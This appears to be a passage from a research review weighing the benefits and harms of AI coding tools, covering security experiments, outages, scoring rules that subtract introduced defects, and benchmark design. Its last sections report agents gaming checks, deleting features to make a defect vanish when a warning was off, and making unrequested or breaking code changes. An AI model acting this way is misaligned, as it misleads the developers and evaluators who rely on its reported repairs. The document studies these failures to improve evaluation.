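Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to change. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned new developers to extend the resulting code without AI. They found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between developers who inherited AI-assisted code and those who inherited code written without AI.

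This experiment is fairly good evidence against a large maintenance penalty from the assistants of late 2024, when it took place. People using those tools still wrote or read most of the code themselves, so the result may not apply to an agent's 500-line pull request. The experiment also measured quality with a code-smell score from a company that employs Borg. Pan and colleagues' experiment with current agents partly supports the result, since agents did as well starting from their own code as from the developers' when their own code passed all the earlier tests.

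Fewer experiments measure security. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired freelance developers to build a small website with user accounts and told them to pay attention to security. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. The researchers checked working submissions for five kinds of flaw and gave a point for each one avoided:

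| Group | Submissions that worked | Average security score (out of 5) | Insecure password storage | Vulnerable to forged requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47 of 53 | 1.81 | 40% | 96% |
| Free Gemini | 41 of 53 | 2.07 | 17% | 93% |
| Paid Gemini | 50 of 53 | 2.26 | 20% | 96% |

The differences in average score were not statistically significant, but Jost and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect only medium-sized effects. Given the spread of scores, the true advantage of paid Gemini over no AI could plausibly be from zero to about 0.9 points. The pattern also makes sense, because a model can supply the standard method for storing passwords safely, while almost everyone forgot to protect the site against forged requests.

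The researchers excluded 30 of the 189 participants, mostly for using AI when told not to or for not using the assigned version of Gemini. Excluding people for what they did after assignment can unbalance the groups. If the weakest developers in the no-AI group secretly used a chatbot, removing them would make working without AI look safer than it is.

Earlier experiments were smaller, and their results conflicted. According to Jost and colleagues, one with 58 students found little extra risk from AI, one with 47 people found that AI made code less secure, and one with 25 found that it made solutions to a harder problem more secure. A small sample can reveal more if each person works both with and without the tool, so that differences in skill cancel out. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) used this design with Copilot, although participants may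 carry what they learn in the first task into the second.

Large companies could run much bigger trials on real work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes trials at Meta that compared engineers who got AI-written patches for reviewers' comments with engineers who got none. The first two, which Meta called "safety" trials, tested whether the patches slowed review and whether engineers accepted them. A trial like this could also count how many defects from each group reach users over the following year, which would be much more useful for estimating a net effect.

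### Outages and incident reviews

Public reviews that clearly blame AI-written code for a serious outage are hard to find, even though outages should be the best-documented harm because companies investigate them. One of the closest examples is a second-hand account from Jost and colleagues, who mention that an outage led Amazon to bring in senior engineers to deal with problems from "Gen-AI-assisted" changes. The account doesn't establish how much of the outage those changes caused.

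People can easily blame AI for failures it didn't cause. A large failure at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 came from a timing error in software that automatically manages internet addresses. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that the published cause had nothing to do with AI-written code.

Several large outages hit the United States in November 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the company's email outage to a hidden defect in the servers that handle connections to the service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers could normally handle all three at once, but the defect made them stop responding. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that the defect came from an earlier fix that had caused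 no visible trouble for more than three months. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, according to Woodruff's *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026).

This seems to be an ordinary human bad fix, and even a study that followed it for 90 days would have counted it as sound.

AI seems to have played an indirect part in other outages that month. In *A failure of implementation*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked failures at US banks and the National Security Agency to botched patches for flaws that AI had found. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. A director at the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. This explanation is plausible, but it rests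 on statements from political staff and industry figures, and on press reports of what the banks told Congress. In *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*, Kitson (2026) says only that the outages may be linked to rushed changes.

If the explanation is right, a study that traced each outage to whoever wrote the faulty code might find no AI-written code. But nobody would have rushed out those patches that month without AI, so the outages count against AI in a comparison of outcomes with and without it. The attacks that the patches prevented count in its favour, but they are much harder to observe.

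Surveys are a poor substitute for incident reviews. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. This figure is weak evidence of the risk per change. If each AI-written change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, an organisation would need only about 1,600 changes to have an 80% chance of at least one. A similar share of organisations have probably had outages because of human-written code.

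### Failures too rare for a trial to detect

Suppose a team merges 300 changes by an agent and none of them causes a security breach. If each change had a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the record is only just strong enough to rule out a rate above 1% with the usual 95% confidence. In general, after $n$ changes with no failures, the highest rate still consistent with the record is roughly

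$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the rule of three. It comes from setting the chance of a clean record, $(1-p)^n$, to 0.05, which makes $np$ about 3 when $p$ is small.

A 1% risk matters a lot when the failure is serious. If a breach takes up 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example, a 1% chance of one is an expected loss of 100 hours per change, far more than the five hours saved by repairing an ordinary defect. To show that the expected loss is below five hours, the team would have to show that fewer than 1 in 2,000 changes cause a breach, which would require about 6,000 changes without one.

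Comparing agents with people takes far more data. If 1 in 10,000 human changes and 2 in 10,000 agent changes cause a serious failure, a study would need about 235,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the total number of pull requests in He and colleagues' study. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* recommends that organisations pool their data, which is probably the only way to get numbers this large.

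The rule of three also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure by the time of the count, but a hidden defect like Microsoft's can still be unnoticed then.

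## Scoring rules that subtract the harm done

Many people choose a coding tool by its benchmark scores, but most of those scores count the defects a tool fixes and leave out the ones it introduces. Scoring rules can subtract the introduced defects in several ways, and different rules can rank the same tools differently.

### Comparing the rules on one example

Suppose two tools attempt the same 100 repair tasks. Tool A repairs 60 defects and introduces 20 new ones, while tool B repairs 45 and introduces 2.

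| Rule | Tool A | Tool B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only | 60 | 45 | A |
| Repairs minus new defects | 40 | 43 | B |
| Each new defect counts half | 50 | 44 | A |
| Each new defect counts triple | 0 | 39 | B |
| A task with any new defect scores zero | 40 to 60 | 43 to 45 | Depends on where the defects fall |
| Any new defect makes the whole score zero | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Separate reporting | 60 repaired, 20 caused | 45 repaired, 2 caused | The reader decides |

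A score that counts only repairs rewards guessing, because a harmful patch scores no worse than no patch. Subtracting new defects from repairs fixes this, but it assumes that a new defect does exactly as much harm as a repair does good.

Weighted subtraction does not make that assumption. If each new defect counts $h$ times as much as a repair, A scores $60 - 20h$ and B scores $45 - 2h$. The scores are equal when $18h = 15$, so A scores higher if $h$ is below about 0.83 and B scores higher if $h$ is above it. A does more harm than good when $h$ is above 3, and B does when $h$ is above 22.5.

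The right weight $h$ depends on the software and the kind of defect. People usually report a bug because it causes them trouble, but Adams found that most faults rarely cause a failure, so $h$ could be well below 0.83 for ordinary bugs. It could be far above 3 for a vulnerability.

SWE-bench applies a veto to each task. In the example, this rule gives A between 40 and 60 points. A gets 40 if its new defects are in 20 of the tasks it repaired, and 60 if they are all in tasks it failed. The rule ignores damage from failed patches, which is reasonable only if somebody rejects those patches before they reach users.

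A veto on the whole run, like the one Lieret and colleagues applied to broken tests, makes sense for unacceptable failures such as wiping a customer database. It is too blunt for common mistakes because it treats 2 new defects the same as 20.

A veto also depends on how well the benchmark detects damage. Jiang and colleagues proposed counting a run only if the code passes its tests and a scan for seven risky patterns. Adding the scan didn't change the ranking of the three agents they tried, but that is weak evidence against the idea because code with one risky pattern could still pass, and two of the agents were the same model under different names.

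Reporting repaired and introduced defects separately makes some comparisons possible without a weight. For example, a tool that repaired 40 defects and caused 5 would be worse than B on both counts. Readers can decide between A and B if the report publishes both counts and the break-even weight of 0.83.

The counts are also uncertain. With 2 new defects in 100 tasks, B's true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. At 7%, B would score 38 under plain subtraction, and A would score higher.

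### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare tests for a disease, since a test that finds more cancers may also send more healthy people for surgery. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed setting the price of a false alarm by asking how likely the disease must be before a doctor would act. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, write the formula as

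$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where:

- $TP$ is the number of true positives, such as men with cancer whom the test sends for a biopsy.
- $FP$ is the number of false positives, such as men without cancer whom it sends for one.
- $n$ is the number of patients.
- $p_t$ is the threshold, the lowest chance of disease at which the doctor would order the biopsy.

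Suppose the doctor's threshold is 10%, meaning that at that risk the doctor thinks a biopsy is only just worthwhile. Out of 10 such patients, one has cancer and nine don't, so the benefit of finding one cancer must equal the harm of nine unnecessary biopsies. Each false alarm therefore subtracts one ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer, which equals $p_t/(1-p_t)$.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical test for dangerous prostate cancers. Among 1,000 men, 100 have such a cancer. The test finds 40 of these cancers and leads to unnecessary biopsies for 90 of the other 900 men. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 40 − 90/9, or 30 per 1,000 men, which is as good as finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy would find all 100 cancers but cause 900 unnecessary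 biopsies, for a net benefit of zero.

A doctor who worries more about missing a cancer might set the threshold at 5%. Each false alarm then subtracts only 1/19 from the net benefit, and giving everyone a biopsy becomes the better choice, with a net benefit of about 53 compared with 35 for the test.

The same formula works for vulnerability reports, where a false positive is a report that wastes a maintainer's time. Suppose one AI scanner sends 100 reports, of which 30 are real, and another sends 20, of which 15 are real. A well-staffed project might check up to 20 reports to find one real flaw, which is a threshold of 5%. The first scanner is then worth 30 − 70/19, or about 26 real flaws, and the second about 15. A tired volunteer might want at least an even chance that a report is real, which is a threshold of 50%. The first scanner is then worth 30 − 70, or −40, and the second is worth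 10. The first scanner ranks higher at thresholds below about 19%, or roughly one real flaw in every five reports, and the second ranks higher above that.

Vickers and Elkin calculate the net benefit at many thresholds and plot it as a curve, so that readers can look up the result for their own threshold. A coding benchmark could similarly plot net benefit against the harm weight $h$. Tool A's line would start at 60 and fall by 20 for each unit of $h$, while tool B's would start at 45 and fall by 2.

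A benchmark's instructions could also state the penalty for a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) suggests asking a model to answer only if its confidence is above $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If $t$ is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The paper proposes adding such thresholds to SWE-bench, which gives no credit for declining to submit a patch.

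It is unclear how well agents would respond to such scoring rules. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a way to train models to answer or abstain according to a stated confidence target, but reports that an earlier method failed to make models behave differently at different targets. Judging whether a patch will break something elsewhere in a large project may also be harder than judging whether an answer to a question is right.

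### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored mistakes

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, seven teams' systems searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities and patched them without human help for about six days. The *Procedures and Scoring Guide* from AIxCC (2025), the contest's official rules, set these points:

| Submission | Points if correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An input that triggers a vulnerability | 1 to 2 | Zero, and lowers accuracy |
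| A patch | 3 to 6 | Zero, and usually lowers accuracy |
| A verdict on a scanner's report | 0.5 to 1 | Zero, and lowers accuracy |
| Matching a triggering input to its patch | 2 to 4 | Loses points, and lowers accuracy |

Immediate submissions earned full points, and a submission's value fell steadily to half by the deadline. A patch had to pass the project's functional tests and stop every known input that triggered the vulnerability, including inputs found by rival teams. This made it harder to score with a patch that blocked only one exploit.

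The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each challenge by

$$1 - (1-r)^4$$

where $r$ is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate. Patches lowered $r$ if they failed to build, fixed no known vulnerability or duplicated another of the team's patches. But a patch that built and then failed the functional tests had no effect on $r$. The organisers reasoned that developers normally revise a patch when tests fail, and that the systems might not be able to run all the tests themselves.

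This penalty is very mild at first. Suppose a team immediately submits 10 correct patches and nothing else, earning 60 points. One useless patch would lower the score by about 0.004 points, so a guess with a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning 6 points would still be worth submitting. Ten useless patches would lower the score to 56.25, and 30 would lower it to about 41. The multiplier can never make a positive score negative, so the score can't show that a system did more harm than good.

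Wrong matches carried a larger penalty. Matching a valid input to the wrong valid patch lost as many points as a correct match would have earned. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, this is a confidence target of about 50%.

The accuracy penalty still decided second place. According to *SoK*, Theori had about 227 points before the penalty and Trail of Bits had 220. Theori lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Trail of Bits finished second with 219.4 and Theori third with 210.7. The difference in prize money between second and third place was $1.5 million. Team Atlanta won with 392.8, largely because its system kept running after the other two had stopped partway through. The final scores therefore measure reliability as well as patch quality.

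DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities and supplied 11 patches for them. *SoK* later counted 25 real vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched. These figures count benefits without subtracting any defects the patches introduced. The scoring formula has no term for new defects either, so a patch that added a bug the tests didn't catch could earn full marks.

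DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, was stricter about damage. The blog post *the only winning move* gives the scoring formula as availability times security times "evaluation". A patch that took a service completely offline would therefore have reduced the score for that program to zero, however secure the patch was.

### A benchmark that counts both

A benchmark designed to estimate the net effect could work like this:

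1. Collect three kinds of task: real defects, defects that researchers plant, and clean code where the right action is to change nothing.
2. Give every tool each task several times, starting from a fresh copy of the project.
3. Give the same tasks to developers, deciding at random who works with the tool and who works without it.
4. After each run, restore the project's original tests and run them along with hidden ones.
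5. Run several independent detectors, such as static analysers and fuzzers, on the code before and after the change.
6. Ask experts who don't know who wrote each change to review a random sample, including changes that passed every check.
7. Where maintainers agree, merge the accepted repairs of real defects, and trace any later bugs for at least six months.
8. Publish repairs and new defects separately, along with the net score at a range of harm weights.

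In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on clean tasks, using 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified with the developers' fix already in place. The five models made needless code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Some of these edits would have broken nothing, but someone would still have had to review them.

When told to reproduce the bug first and to leave the code alone if it was already fixed, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left already-fixed code alone in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. But when an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug properly, it wrongly did nothing in 94% of cases, up from 77%. A benchmark therefore needs both kinds of task, because a tool that never changed anything would get a perfect score on already-fixed code alone.

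*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates the value of restoring the original tests. In some projects, an instruction file described the code incorrectly. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the original tests failed in 17 of those 20. In one project, it replaced a data type with plain text, so the old tests could no longer load. Codex was following the file's instructions, so it isn't entirely to blame, but the changes would still have broken any other code that relied on the old version.

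Repeated runs are useful only if the score counts all of them. Many benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A tool that repairs a defect half the time and breaks something the other half would have a pass@5 of 97%. Jiang and colleagues point out that a developer normally runs an agent once and needs it to work.

Running the same task five times is also less informative than running five different tasks. Wynter ran each model five times on 25 faulty pull requests, and the smallest model repaired 69% with help from an external checker. If all 125 runs were independent, the margin of error would span about 60% to 76%. Allowing for differences in difficulty between the pull requests widens that range to 54% to 82%.

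For *SoK*, experts took two person-weeks to review the patches that two simple agents wrote for the contest's 63 vulnerabilities. In a benchmark with thousands of changes, experts could review only a sample, which is enough to estimate how many defects the automatic checks miss.

The human comparison and the follow-up have the least precedent. Jost and colleagues compared developers working with and without AI, but on one small new website rather than on repairs to existing projects. Field studies follow real changes over time but don't assign the tool at random. No published benchmark seems to combine all the steps or report agents' scores across a range of harm weights. Paying developers to do hundreds of repairs is expensive, and a newer model could replace the one under test during the six-month follow-up. The researchers could publish the early results immediately and revise them after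 the follow-up.

### How the scores could mislead

An agent may learn to satisfy the detector instead of repairing the defect. In Wynter's experiment, the checker normally warned the agent if it had removed a file that the pull request added. With the warning off, the medium-sized model removed the defect by deleting the feature in 29 of 125 runs, compared with 2 when it was on. The largest model did so in 17 runs, compared with none.

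Even with the warning on, an automatic scorer judged that the smallest model had repaired 86% of the pull requests, but only 69% also compiled and kept their features. The agents had no tools for compiling the code, so they might have caught some of these errors in normal use. The detectors used to grade the work should therefore differ from those the agent can use.

The AI Cyber Challenge banned several tricks of this kind. One example in its rules is a program that crashes because it frees the same memory twice. Deleting every instruction that frees memory would stop the crash but make the program use more and more memory. The rules also banned changes that merely hid a fault from the crash detectors, and enforcing any of these bans requires someone to read the patches.

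Planted defects may be unlike real ones. The challenge's organisers wrote most of theirs by hand, drawing on old flaws, so that models couldn't have memorised the fixes. But some were artificial backdoors that a system could recognise by the word "flag" and repair by deleting them. A system could also have found the organisers' changes by comparing the contest's code with the public version, though the rules prohibited this. Reporting the results for planted and real defects separately would show whether the planted ones favour some tools.

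Real defects are more exposed to contamination. Gloaguen and colleagues built their clean tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so a model that had memorised the developers' fix might detect that the fix was already in the code and look more cautious than it would in unfamiliar code. Using only recent defects, as Mierczuk and colleagues did, reduces this risk but requires new tasks for each generation of models.

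Finally, the tasks themselves may be faulty. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. People and language models had reviewed the tasks before release, and testers had tried to cheat on them, but the audit still found problems in 28 (31%). In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task asked agents to speed up a database query, and the tests also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention. Another 43% depended on software or websites that had changed since release, and 29% had problems with the setup, such as too little memory. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

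When Buchanan and colleagues retested 19 agents on the repaired tasks, the rankings stayed largely the same, though some agents moved by up to three places. Finding the faults also took human judgement. Their figures imply that the AI auditors flagged about 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and missed 8 others that did.

Faulty tasks distort a count of new defects more than a count of repairs, because new defects are rarer. Suppose three of the 100 tasks in the first example wrongly recorded a new defect against every tool. A's count would rise from 20 to 23 and B's from 2 to 5. B would then appear to cause about a fifth as many new defects as A, when the true figure is a tenth.
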